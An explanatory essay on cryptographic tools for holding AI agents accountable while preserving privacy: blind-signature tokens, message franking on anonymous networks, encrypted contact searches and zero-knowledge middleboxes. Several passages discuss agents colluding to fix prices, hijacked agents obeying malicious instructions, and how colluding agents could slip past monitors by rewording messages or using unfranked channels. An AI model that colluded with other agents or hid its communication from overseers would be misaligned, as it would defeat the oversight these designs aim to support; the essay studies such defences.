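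The usual explanation starts with blind signatures, which Chaum invented soon after the mixnet. An issuer checks an agent's owner and then signs a token without seeing the token itself. In the textbook version, the issuer publishes two numbers, $n$ and $e$, and keeps a third, $d$, secret. The agent picks a serial number $m$ and a random number $r$, and sends the issuer $mr^e$. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by $n$. The issuer signs by raising what it receives to the power $d$:

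$$(mr^e)^d = m^d r \pmod n.$$

The agent divides by $r$ and keeps $m^d$, the issuer's signature on a serial number the issuer has never seen. With toy values of $n=33$, $e=3$ and $d=7$, suppose the agent picks $m=5$ and $r=2$. It sends 7 and receives 28, which it divides by 2 to get 14. Later it shows a vendor 5 and 14. The vendor divides $14^3$ by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the serial number and confirms that the signature is genuine.

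The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the vendor has seen only 5 and 14. Any other request in the issuer's records could have produced the same token with a different $r$, so the issuer and vendor can't identify the agent by comparing these numbers. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and add further protections.

Vendors can reject a serial number that has already been used, and the issuer can limit how many tokens each owner gets. If every verified owner receives 100 tokens a day, an owner posing as 1,000 agents can still make only 100 requests a day. This limits Sybil attacks without anyone examining the communication graph.

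A token hides an agent only among others with the same kind of token. If 10,000 agents hold one that shows only that they are authorised, a vendor learns very little from it, but a credential stating that its holder has completed exactly 4,117 jobs may fit only one agent. The agent also needs separate protection on the network. A bank that is legally required to identify its customers can't accept a token that hides them.

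Reputation is harder to make private than authorisation. Dangol suggests that a verifier could attest that an agent had completed a certain number of jobs to a certain standard, and the agent could show this to new customers without naming the old ones. Alternatively, two agents could each remember how their past dealings with each other went. This needs no third party, but doesn't help when they first meet.

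Neither approach is compatible with a reputation system that watches everyone. Such a system might give more weight to ratings from agents that are themselves well rated:

$$R_i = \sum_j T_{ij} R_j,$$

where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s reputation and $T_{ij}$ is the weight of agent $j$'s rating of it. To fill in the table of $T_{ij}$, the system has to know who dealt with whom, so the table is itself a version of the communication graph. Dangol therefore regards this kind of reputation system as a form of surveillance, and as fundamentally incompatible with unlinkability.

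Watching everyone has advantages. Four fake identities that praise only one another stand out in the table, but they may go unnoticed if each just presents a good reference. An agent that chooses which references to show can also leave out the bad ones. A verifier could prevent this by certifying the agent's full record, including complaints, but it would have to learn about every job. Unless customers could report results anonymously, the verifier would end up with a log of that agent's contacts.

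Unlinkable credentials also can't help an investigator reconstruct a conspiracy afterwards. Suppose a regulator finds in June that several sellers' agents have been fixing prices since January, and wants to know which other agents took part. It could search the logs of the services they used if agents had stable identifiers, but logs of unlinkable tokens would show only that some authorised agents had been there. Even if the issuer and every service handed over all their token records, the regulator couldn't tell whose agents they were.

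If the connection were also deniable, even a seller who confessed couldn't cryptographically prove that the others took part. The regulator would have to rely on testimony, prices, payments and any logs the owners had kept.

An issuer could preserve some ability to trace agents by including the owner's name in each token, encrypted so that only a designated authority could read it. An investigator could then ask the authority to identify the holder of a suspicious token. But the authority would have the power to identify every token holder, which brings back the risks of exceptional access. It also couldn't identify agents that had colluded on a channel that didn't require tokens.

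## Letting recipients report abuse from hidden senders

An authority that can identify every token holder has more power than most complaints require. It would often be enough to identify the sender of one abusive message, at the recipient's request, and leave everyone else hidden. Message franking is a cryptographic method that lets a recipient prove to a moderator who sent an abusive message. Facebook introduced it for encrypted chats between people, and Messenger and WhatsApp use it, according to *Abuse Reporting for Metadata-Hiding Communication Based on Secret Sharing* (Eskandarian, 2024). The original method fails on a network that hides senders, but since 2019 researchers have designed several versions that work there.

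### How ordinary franking works

On an unencrypted platform, the moderator can look up any message that a user reports. On an encrypted one, it has only the recipient's word, and anyone can type out a message and claim to have received it. Gregoire, Pierce and Eskandarian, in *Onion Franking*, describe how franking supplies the missing evidence:

1. The sender picks a random number $k_f$ and computes a commitment to the message $m$, written $c_2 = \text{Commit}(k_f, m)$. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the message but fits no other. The sender encrypts $m$ and $k_f$ for the recipient and attaches the commitment.
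2. The platform can't read the message, but it knows who is sending it. It records the sender's identity and the time as the context, $ctx$, and computes a tag $\sigma = \text{MAC}(k_m, (c_2, ctx))$. Only someone with the platform's secret key $k_m$ can make or check this tag.
3. The recipient's software decrypts the message and checks that the commitment fits. If it doesn't, the software discards the message.
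4. To report the message, the recipient sends the moderator $m$, $k_f$, $c_2$, $ctx$ and $\sigma$. The moderator, which here is the platform itself, checks that the tag fits the commitment and context, and that the commitment fits the message.

The commitment no longer matches if the recipient changes a word of the message, and the tag no longer matches if they change the sender's name. The platform learns nothing about the content of unreported messages.

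Messenger, however, used a faster form of encryption for images and videos. *Fast Message Franking*, by Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, showed how a sender could exploit this to deliver an abusive image that the recipient couldn't report.

A digital signature from the sender would be simpler, but anyone could verify it. *Privacy-Preserving Accountability in Online Messaging* (Tyagi, 2023) illustrates the danger with two hacked election campaigns. The Clinton campaign couldn't deny writing the emails that WikiLeaks published in 2016, because they carried cryptographic signatures. The Macron campaign had planted decoys among its messages and could deny the ones that leaked in 2017, because they had no such signatures. Franking preserves deniability because the moderator could have used $k_m$ to make a tag for any message, so a tag proves nothing to anyone else.

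If the platform can't see who is sending a message, it can't put the sender's name in the context. The sender could include a name in the message instead, but then Charlie could write "Alice", and the recipient would have apparently valid evidence that Alice sent it.

### A signature that only two parties can check

*Asymmetric Message Franking* (Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) solved this problem by replacing the platform's tag with a special signature from the sender that only the recipient and the moderator can check. The platform isn't involved, so it doesn't need to know who the sender is, and a separate organisation can act as moderator.

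The signature proves that one of two things is true. Either the signer has the sender's secret key, or the signer knows the exponent behind a certain number $J$ in the signature. Suppose the moderator's public key is $g^y$, where only the moderator knows $y$. An honest sender picks a random $\alpha$ and includes

$$g^\alpha \quad \text{and} \quad J = (g^y)^\alpha = g^{\alpha y}.$$

The sender doesn't know $y$, so it doesn't know the exponent $\alpha y$ and must use its secret key to complete the proof. A forger without that key has to choose $J = g^u$ for some $u$ that it knows. The moderator can detect the forgery by raising $g^\alpha$ to the power $y$, which gives $J$ for the honest sender but not for the forger. Others can't tell the two signatures apart because they don't know $y$.

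With this signature alone, the recipient couldn't tell whether the moderator would accept a report, so an abuser could send messages that nobody could report. The sender therefore also proves to the recipient that the moderator's check will succeed.

Tyagi and colleagues wrote forgery programs to make denials credible. One needs only public keys, another uses the recipient's secret key, and a third uses the moderator's. If hackers steal and publish either secret key along with a message, the sender can point out that the hackers could have forged the message. But this also lets a dishonest moderator forge a message that even the recipient will believe.

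The signature is less than 500 bytes, and Tyagi and colleagues processed it in less than 10 milliseconds. They also tried it on private Twitter messages, with a separate moderation service that scored reported messages for toxicity.

### Tokens that contain the sender's name

*Hecate* (Issa, Alhaddad and Varia, 2022) moves much of the work to before the sender writes anything. The sender first identifies itself to the moderator and collects a batch of tokens, then uses one for each message. Each token contains the sender's identity, encrypted so that only the moderator can read it, and a one-time signing key.

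Issa (2022), in *Towards secure computation for people*, explains how the sender ties a token to a message. Let $x_1$ be the encrypted identity and $H(m)$ a short digital fingerprint of the message. The sender computes

$$x_2 = H(m) \oplus x_1,$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the encrypted identity is 1011 and the fingerprint is 0110, then $x_2$ is 1101. The sender signs $x_2$ with the one-time key and sends it with the token and the message. The recipient combines 1011 with 1101, gets 0110, and checks that this matches the message's fingerprint. The recipient still can't read the identity, but the moderator can decrypt it if it receives a report.

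The moderator made the one-time key and could have signed any message with it, so it can't convince anyone else that the sender wrote the message. But the moderator learns how many tokens each sender collects. For agents that send thousands of messages a day, that count would be a rough measure of their activity, though it wouldn't show whom they contacted.

Hecate also lets people forward messages, and a report then identifies the original author. This could help trace a malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent, since a report from the tenth agent would identify the first. But if an agent copies the text into a new message, the moderator will treat that agent as the author. Issa doesn't expect this to be a problem among people, because they have little reason to take the blame for someone else's abuse. Agents may well rephrase a task before passing it on, so reports would probably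 fail to identify the original author more often.

In a test with a Signal client, Hecate added just under a millisecond to the 36 milliseconds a message took to arrive. Issa estimates that 100 billion tokens a day, roughly one for each WhatsApp message, would cost 35 cents in computing, but the price given for a batch of 10,000 implies about $35. Ra1issa's *Hecate* software is a prototype and carries a warning not to trust it with sensitive data.

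### Franking inside a mixnet

Both methods work on any network. Later researchers made franking faster by adapting it to particular kinds of network, in which at least one server knows who the sender is.

Eskandarian's shared franking is for systems where the sender splits each message into random-looking shares and sends one to each of several servers. No single server can read the message, but every server can identify who uploaded the shares. One server acts as the moderator and tags the message before the servers shuffle it with other messages.

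Onion Franking, which Gregoire and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025, does something similar for mixnets. The first server on the route has a direct connection to the sender, so it can act as the moderator and tag the message's commitment. But if the tag stayed the same along the route, every later server could use it to recognise the message.

The sender therefore gives each server a random mask, $r_i$, to combine with the tag and the data attached to it. After $N$ servers, the recipient gets

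$$\text{masked data} = (c_2, ctx, \sigma, \sigma_c) \oplus r_1 \oplus \dots \oplus r_N.$$

Suppose the tag is 1010 and there are two servers with masks 0110 and 0011. The first server changes the tag to 1100, and the second changes that to 1111. The sender generated both masks from a random seed, which it included in the encrypted message. The recipient uses the seed to recreate the masks, applies them again and gets back 1010.

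A dishonest sender might give the servers masks that don't match the seed, so that the recipient could read the message but not report it. The first server therefore adds a checksum, $\sigma_c$. If the checksum doesn't match after unmasking, the recipient's software discards the message.

The recipient can also send its report through the mixnet, so that the moderator learns who sent the message but not who received it. The recipient stays hidden because the report leaves out the seed, which a dishonest moderator could use to recreate the masks, recognise the tag as it left the last server, and trace it to the recipient. An unreported message reveals neither the sender nor the recipient.

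Gregoire and colleagues compared the schemes using 100-byte messages, with two servers for designs that need several. The times are in microseconds and exclude network delay.

| Scheme | Who can moderate | Prepare a message | Read it | Check a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary franking | The platform | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Asymmetric message franking | Any organisation with a public key | 233 | 225 | 225 |
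| Hecate | Whoever issues the tokens | 16 | 100 | 102 |
| Shared franking | One of the servers | 8.6 | 8.6 | 11 |
| Onion Franking, fastest version | The first server | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Speed is unlikely to decide which scheme agents use. Even the slowest adds less than half a millisecond to sending and reading a message, while Nym's mixes hold each packet for about 150 milliseconds in total. On a five-server route like Nym's, a compact version of Onion Franking would add 538 bytes, or about a quarter of one packet.

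The choice of moderator matters more. If agents enter a mixnet through many gateways, each gateway would have to moderate its own clients or share a key with the others. The first server's operator also has to record the true sender and make a valid tag. If the tag is invalid, nobody will notice until a report fails.

Gregoire and colleagues offer two defences against bad tags. The server can prove that each tag is valid, which takes it about 0.2 milliseconds. Or the sender can attach several commitments, only one of which belongs to the real message, and the recipient immediately reports the others as a test. With three commitments, a server that spoils one at random has a one in three chance of picking the real one and escaping notice. Its chance of doing this ten times in a row is about 1 in 59,000. Only the proof helps if the sender and the server are working together.

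### A fraudulent offer

Researchers designed these schemes for people. Gregoire and colleagues suggest further uses in web browsing, payment apps and sensor networks, but they don't discuss AI agents, so the following case is an extrapolation from their design.

A firm's purchasing agent receives an offer over a mixnet that uses Onion Franking. The sender claims to be a well-known manufacturer's sales agent and offers 400 laptops at \$300 each if the buyer pays a 10% deposit by noon. The firm pays the \$12,000 deposit, and no laptops arrive. Its agent reports the offer to the moderator.

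If the checks succeed and the first server was honest, the moderator can conclude that a particular client sent this exact offer at the recorded time. The buyer can't have invented it or raised the deposit afterwards. Franking would prevent some of the false reports that worried the researchers who proposed incident reporting for agents. If the manufacturer's real agents use a different account, the moderator also has good evidence of impersonation.

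But the moderator may not know who the fraudster is. The context contains only the information the first server had about its client, which might be a network address or an account paid for with an unlinkable credential. To identify a person or company, the moderator would need an identity check from when the account was opened, or records from the company that handled the deposit.

The report also doesn't prove fraud. A fraudulent offer can use the same words as a genuine one, so the moderator needs other evidence to learn whether the laptops arrived. The report doesn't show whether the sender's owner planned the fraud or someone had hijacked the agent. The buyer also chooses which messages to report. If the seller withdrew the offer ten minutes later, the buyer could leave out the withdrawal, and the seller would struggle to prove it had sent one because only the buyer received the tag.

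The moderator can act on its own conclusion, for example by banning the account. *Abuse Reporting and Enforcement for Third-Party Moderators in Private Messaging* (Gregoire, Keegan and Eskandarian, 2026) proposes revocable credentials that would let a moderator do this without the platform's help. But a ban achieves little if the fraudster can open another account in seconds.

If the moderator passes the case to the police, the police have to take the moderator's word about who sent the offer, because the evidence is deniable to everyone else. Firms may not want this much deniability. A buyer could refuse any large offer that lacks an ordinary digital signature, which a court could check. Franking is better suited to messages that honest senders wouldn't want to sign, such as early enquiries about a confidential purchase.

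Moderators and recipients can also misuse reports. A recipient can report a harmless message just to reveal its sender to the moderator. This usually matters little among people, because the recipient already knows who wrote the message. But an agent with an unlinkable credential may be anonymous even to the recipient. Eskandarian warns that senders then lose more privacy through franking, and considers it unsuitable for general-purpose platforms where recipients don't know who the sender is. A company that both moderated the network and ran agents on it could unmask anyone who wrote to its agents.

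Some researchers have tried to limit the moderator's power. *Mild Asymmetric Message Franking* (2024) proposes restricting moderation to illegal messages. *Committee Moderation on Encrypted Messaging Platforms* (Pattison and Hopper, 2023) extends Hecate so that a group of moderators must agree before they can identify a sender. Issa also describes FACTS, which reveals a message's origin only after enough complaints. That would be a weak safeguard among agents unless the system counted complaints by owner rather than by agent, because one owner could run enough agents to supply all the complaints.

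### Harms that nobody reports

Fraud, spam, impersonation and malicious instructions all have an unwilling recipient, who has a reason to report them and can use franking to provide evidence. But the recipient must first notice the harm. A hijacked agent may obey a malicious instruction instead of reporting it, and its owner can report the message later only if the agent kept both the message and the franking tag.

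When agents collude, both the sender and the recipient want to keep it secret. If two sellers' agents agree on a price, each can prove what the other wrote but has no reason to, and the buyers who overpay have no message to report. Investigators likewise found no agent that had reported the others before the Hugging Face breach.

Franking is most useful against a cartel when someone is trying to start one. An organiser has to approach its rivals, and an honest rival is an unwilling recipient. Suppose each rival independently has a 20% chance of reporting the invitation. An organiser that approaches two rivals then has a 36% chance of being reported, and one that approaches ten has an 89% chance. But agents that run on the same model may well make the same choice, so approaching more rivals might hardly increase the organiser's risk.

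A member may also turn against the cartel later. Competition authorities encourage this by offering lower fines to the first firm that confesses. Franking would let that firm prove to the moderator what the other members wrote, though those members could still deny it to everyone else. The authority would therefore have to be the moderator or trust it.

Even this works only if the cartel used a channel with franking. An honest recipient's software discards messages without a valid tag, but two willing parties can use other software. If one of them later confesses, it will have no tags as evidence.

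## Checking encrypted records without reading all of them

When nobody reports a conspiracy, investigators have to search for it, and most of the records they search will be about innocent people. Cryptographers have designed searches that reveal only the matching entries and leave the rest encrypted. They have also found ways for a sender to prove that an encrypted message obeys a rule without revealing the message. Most of this work began with phone records and web browsing, and researchers have applied only some of it to AI agents.

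### One phone among 150,000

Two men robbed 16 rural banks in Arizona and Colorado. According to HuffPost, someone saw one of them using a mobile phone near a bank, and the FBI then obtained lists of every phone that had connected to the towers near three of the robberies. The lists held about 150,000 numbers in total. Only one number was on all three, and it belonged to one of the robbers.

The FBI had also collected the numbers of nearly 150,000 other people. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a search that would have revealed only the robber's number. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, made the search faster and added a second kind. They point out that the public doesn't know whether the FBI kept the other numbers, shared them or investigated anyone else on the lists.

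Their method is a form of private set intersection, which finds the entries that several encrypted lists have in common without decrypting the others. Three authorities each hold a private key, and every number in the lists is encrypted under all three matching public keys. The authorities can't simply compare the encrypted lists, because this type of encryption (ElGamal) adds fresh randomness each time, so the same phone number looks different in each list. They first have to replace it with encryption that has no randomness:

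1. The first authority removes its own ElGamal layer from every entry and adds a new layer with a temporary secret key. The other authorities' layers still hide the number.
2. The second and third authorities do the same, which leaves each entry with three temporary layers.
3. The same phone number now produces the same code in every list. The authorities compare the codes and count how many appear in all three lists.
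4. If the count is acceptable, each authority removes its temporary layer from the matching entries only. The authorities then delete their temporary keys.

The temporary layers use the Pohlig-Hellman cipher, which raises a number $m$ to a secret power and keeps the remainder after division by a prime $p$. With three secret powers, the final code is

$$m^{k_1 k_2 k_3} \bmod p.$$

The order of the layers makes no difference, so each authority can start on a different list. In a toy version with $p = 23$ and two authorities whose powers are 3 and 5, the number 2 becomes 8 and then 16 if the first authority goes first. If the second authority goes first, 2 becomes 9 and then 16. The number 3 becomes 12 in either order.

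In the 2016 test, three servers processed 150,000 entries in about ten and a half minutes, which is fast enough for an investigation that takes days. The original program took almost two hours.

The robberies also suited the method unusually well, because few people happen to be near several rural banks during the robberies. Three lists of 50,000 phones drawn at random from five million would have about five in common.

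### Why several authorities hold the keys

HuffPost describes how the three branches of the US government could share control over unlocking records. An intelligence agency requests a warrant, a judge signs it digitally, and a body that answers to the legislature confirms that it has counted the warrant in its published statistics. They can unlock records only after all three steps, and each can refuse.

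The warrant can list the phone towers and times of interest without naming a suspect, and limit how many phones the search may reveal. If the three robberies had coincided with three pop concerts, thousands of fans might have been on every list. The authorities would see that there were too many matches and stop before decrypting any of them.

Splitting the keys also protects against theft. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance of stealing any one authority's key in a given year, the same risk as for the earlier central record of agents' contacts. If the thefts are independent, their chance of stealing all three in one year is $0.02^3$, or 8 in a million. But the risks aren't independent if one government can order all three authorities to hand over their keys. Segal and colleagues accept that if every authority colludes, the public is no better protected than it is now.

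### Following contacts without reading their numbers

Investigators who have a suspect often want to search outwards through that person's contacts, hop by hop, as the NSA did with its bulk phone records. Segal and colleagues designed a version in which the phone carriers keep the records and the authorities receive only encrypted phone numbers.

The authorities first agree on a warrant, which names a target, the number of hops to search, and a limit on how many contacts a phone can have before the search stops there. The search then proceeds in steps:

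1. The authorities encrypt the target's number so that only the target's carrier can read it. All of them sign the request, and the carrier ignores any request with a signature missing.
2. The carrier looks up the target's contacts. It sends back the target's number, encrypted for all the authorities jointly, and each contact's number, encrypted for that contact's own carrier.
3. The authorities add the target's encrypted number to their results. They forward each contact's encrypted number to the right carrier as a new request, with one hop fewer to go.
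4. The carriers and authorities repeat this until no hops remain.

The limit on contacts stops the search from spreading through numbers that many people call. If the target phones a popular pizza restaurant, all the restaurant's other recent customers are two hops from the target. With a limit of 100 contacts, the results would still include the restaurant's number, but the search wouldn't continue to its customers.

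At the end, the authorities have a long list of encrypted numbers that none of them can read alone. They are supposed to intersect it with other encrypted lists and decrypt only the matches. *Privacy-Preserving Lawful Contact Chaining*, by Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, gives a terrorist watch list as an example of such a list.

If everyone has 30 contacts, the third hop alone reaches 27,000 people. To test a search of this size, Segal and colleagues took the contacts of 1.6 million users of a Slovak social network and divided them among four simulated carriers. A search that returned 27,338 encrypted numbers took just under two minutes, and one that returned 149,535 took a little over ten minutes. The same searches without encryption took at most ten seconds of computing time, so most of the time goes to protecting privacy.

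The carriers learn more than the authorities do, because they see the warrant and which of their own customers the search reached. This could help them notice abuse. The authorities learn how many hops each encrypted number is from the target and, in the version tested, which carrier serves it.

These protections assume that everyone follows the procedure, that at least one authority does not collude with the others, and that no carrier colludes with any authority. A participant who broke the rules could insert false data to incriminate someone. Segal and colleagues suggest that further cryptographic proofs might prevent this, but did not build them.

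### Would these searches work on agents?

Both searches need records with lasting identifiers. A phone keeps its number as it moves from one tower to the next, but an agent that used a fresh identifier each time would look like three different agents in three lists, and the intersection would miss it. A mixnet creates a bigger problem. None of its servers can identify both ends of a conversation, so the authorities would have no equivalent of the phone carrier to ask for records.

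*Seldom* (2024) describes an anonymity network that sends traffic through a series of relays, which keep an encrypted record of the client's identity. Only a consortium can decrypt this record, and it could do so to identify the client behind a suspicious connection. Identifying one client is much narrower than a contact search, which follows links through the whole communication graph.

Without help from the network, the records would have to come from the agents' owners. Segal and colleagues trust phone companies partly because those companies have no business reason to break the procedure, but two sellers whose agents are fixing prices do have one. If the sellers had to supply the records, the first to receive a warrant would learn that it was under investigation and could leave its partner out of the reply.

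The searches would work better if the agents' messages passed through several ordinary relays, which usually aren't suspects and can see who writes to whom in the traffic they handle. The overseer would then learn much less than if it had the whole graph, but the agents would have no metadata privacy from the relays. A single relay that carried all the traffic could run the contact search by itself, without the exchange of encrypted numbers.

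Agents that serve many customers would also complicate the results. A payment agent with a million customers would appear in nearly every list, so intersecting the lists would often reveal little besides that agent. In a contact search, the limit on contacts would hide any colluders connected only through such an agent, unless investigators had a reason to start a new search from it.

### Checking messages as they pass

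Many organisations inspect traffic in transit with middleboxes, devices that sit between a user and the internet and block whatever breaks a rule. American schools, for example, have to block adult websites, and they do this by checking which domain names their users look up. If users encrypt those lookups, the middlebox can no longer read them.

*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways to restore the check. With mcTLS, the user and the website give the middlebox keys to selected parts of their traffic. BlindBox sends a second copy of each message, which the middlebox can search for keywords without reading the rest. EndBox moves the check to a sealed part of the processor in the user's own computer.

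| Design | What the middlebox learns | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting proxy | Everything | Users who let it decrypt their traffic |
| mcTLS | The parts it has keys for | Changes to websites as well as users' software |
| BlindBox | Which listed keywords appear | The same changes, and websites that check that the two copies match |
| EndBox | That the traffic passed a check on the user's computer | Trusted hardware in every user's computer |
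| Zero-knowledge middlebox | That the message obeys the rule | Changes to users' software and a lot of computing |

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the user's software proves that it knows a key $K$ that decrypts the packet $C$ into a message that obeys the rule $P$:

$$P(\text{Dec}(K, C)) = 1.$$

The middlebox has $C$ and $P$ but never sees $K$ or the message. The user's software also has to prove that $K$ is the key it agreed with the website. Otherwise, the software could send a forbidden message and give a proof about a harmless one. This is possible because TLS 1.3, the current web encryption standard, doesn't guarantee that a packet can be decrypted in only one way. Grubbs and colleagues solved this by using the connection's setup messages, which commit the user to a single key.

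To enforce a list of blocked websites, the software has to prove that a hidden name is not on the list. If the list is in alphabetical order, it can do this by finding the two neighbouring entries that the name would fall between. For example, if "maple" and "oak" are next to each other on the list, then "nettle" can't be on it. The proof shows that two such neighbours exist without revealing them. It worked with a list of two million domains.

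The middlebox took 2 to 5 milliseconds to check a proof, but the user's computer took about 14 seconds to produce the first proof for a connection and 3 to 8 seconds for each later one. The user's computer also had to store hundreds of megabytes of data. The method was nearly practical for domain lookups, which can share one long connection, but far too slow for most other traffic.

In *Zombie*, Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues reduced the delay for a lookup to less than 300 milliseconds by doing some of the work in advance. Some encryption combines the message with a "pad", a string of random-looking bits that depends on the key but not on the message, so the computer can prepare the pad and prove that it is correct while the user is idle. If the middlebox lets messages through and checks the proofs afterwards, users notice no delay, but a forbidden message may reach its destination before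 the middlebox detects it.

Zombie's middlebox could handle only 380 small packets a second, even when it checked proofs in batches. The A2A workflows that Dangol recorded averaged 376 messages each, so at that speed the middlebox could check about one workflow a second.

### What kinds of rule can a sender prove?

Zombie can also check for words and patterns. One of its rules looks for a number formatted like a driving licence number within 100 characters of a phrase such as "driver's license". Generating a proof for five such rules took about 0.2 seconds for a 100-byte message. For a 2,000-byte message, it took 6.4 seconds and about 10 gigabytes of memory. The rules have to be public. They also apply to one packet at a time, so the current version can't detect a pattern that builds up over a conversation.

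A proof can also show that a message is going to an approved destination. Grubbs and colleagues tested this with a lookup service that hides each lookup's final destination from the local network. The user's software proved that the lookup was going to an approved provider. The test allowed only one provider, but with a longer list the proof wouldn't have to reveal which one the user chose. A firm might use a similar rule to limit its agents to approved partners, though two sellers could still approve each other.

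Proofs between agents can be much faster when the rule concerns a single number. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that wants to place a \$7.35 million order for a client with a \$10 million limit. A second agent has to confirm that the order is within the limit but doesn't need to know its size.

The trading agent sends a commitment to the order's value $v$, which hides the number but prevents the agent from changing it later. Anyone can subtract one commitment from another without opening either, so the gateway that checks the proof can calculate a commitment to $L - v$, where $L$ is the limit. The trading agent then proves that

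$$0 \le v < 2^{32} \quad \text{and} \quad 0 \le L - v < 2^{32},$$

with all amounts in cents. For this order, $L - v$ is \$2.65 million, so both statements are true. For a \$12.5 million order it would be negative, and the agent couldn't produce a valid proof. An honest proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1 millisecond to check, and the system worked over both MCP and A2A.

The proof covers the number the agent committed to, which might not be the number in the firm's order book. Gopalakrishna proposes using secure hardware to certify which program read the number, but has tested this only with a simulated certifying authority. The gateway can still see which agent asked for which check and when, so a burst of checks on order limits would reveal that someone was trading.

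Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, designed a system that lets an agent prove to an outside auditor how many messages of each type a conversation over MCP contained, without showing their text. The agent does this after the conversation ends. The system recognises eight types of message, each at most 64 bytes long. The auditor also learns which two agents are talking and when each session starts and ends, so it can build the communication graph even though it can't read the messages.

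The auditor also receives a hash of each message, a short code calculated from its text. Anyone who guesses a short message can confirm the guess by calculating the same code. Because the agent supplies the messages for its own proof, two colluding agents could prove something about messages they never sent.

All these systems can check facts such as a domain name, an amount or a message type. Collusion is much harder to turn into a rule. In the simulated market described earlier, one agent proposed that all sellers ask 63 in the next round. A rule could block any message that contained both a price and the words "next round". But it would also block a supplier's honest offer to cut its price in the next round of bidding, and it would miss the agent's proposal if it were worded differently.

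A language model might recognise the proposal, but nobody can yet prove quickly that a model has judged a hidden message correctly. Gopalakrishna cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Such a proof would show only that the model ran as claimed, not that its judgement was right, and in the blackjack tests a capable model could flag every honest game as collusion.

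Grubbs and colleagues also chose not to stop determined users from bypassing the check, because they thought doing so would amount to censorship. Their middlebox is meant to enforce a default for ordinary users, so it is more useful against an agent that leaks a client's details by mistake than against one that is trying to hide something.

### Who approves the search and writes the rule?

A contact search can enforce the limits in a warrant, but it can't check whether those limits are reasonable. In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford discuss the objection that a compliant court could set a limit so high that the authorities may decrypt everything. They reply that surveillance already works this way, and that voters and courts could demand something better.

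In early 2009, the NSA was checking new records in its phone programme against a list of numbers, most of which had not met the required standard of suspicion. With split keys, it would have needed other authorities' signatures to do this. But those authorities would have prevented it only if they had examined the grounds for each number instead of signing whatever the NSA sent them.

Middleboxes likewise depend on whoever writes the rule, who can block newspapers as easily as fraudulent websites. If the list of blocked websites is public, users can at least see what is on it. Grubbs and colleagues also outline a way to hide the list from users, which would protect a company's proprietary list but make abuse harder to notice.

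Feigenbaum and Ford take seriously another objection, which applies directly to mixnets. Police who rely on records of contacts may resist any new network that doesn't create them. A private way to search those records makes it easier to defend keeping them, which may delay the move to a network that protects everyone better. Paul Syverson calls this "function drag". Feigenbaum and Ford still support the research because they expect governments to collect the records anyway and would rather the collection had safeguards.

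That reply is weaker for agents. Phone companies already kept call records when Segal and colleagues designed their searches, but many of the systems that will carry messages between agents don't exist yet. Before a regulator could run a contact search, it would have to make someone record which agents are in contact. A carrier that kept those records in readable form could leak or misuse them even if the regulator never ran a search.
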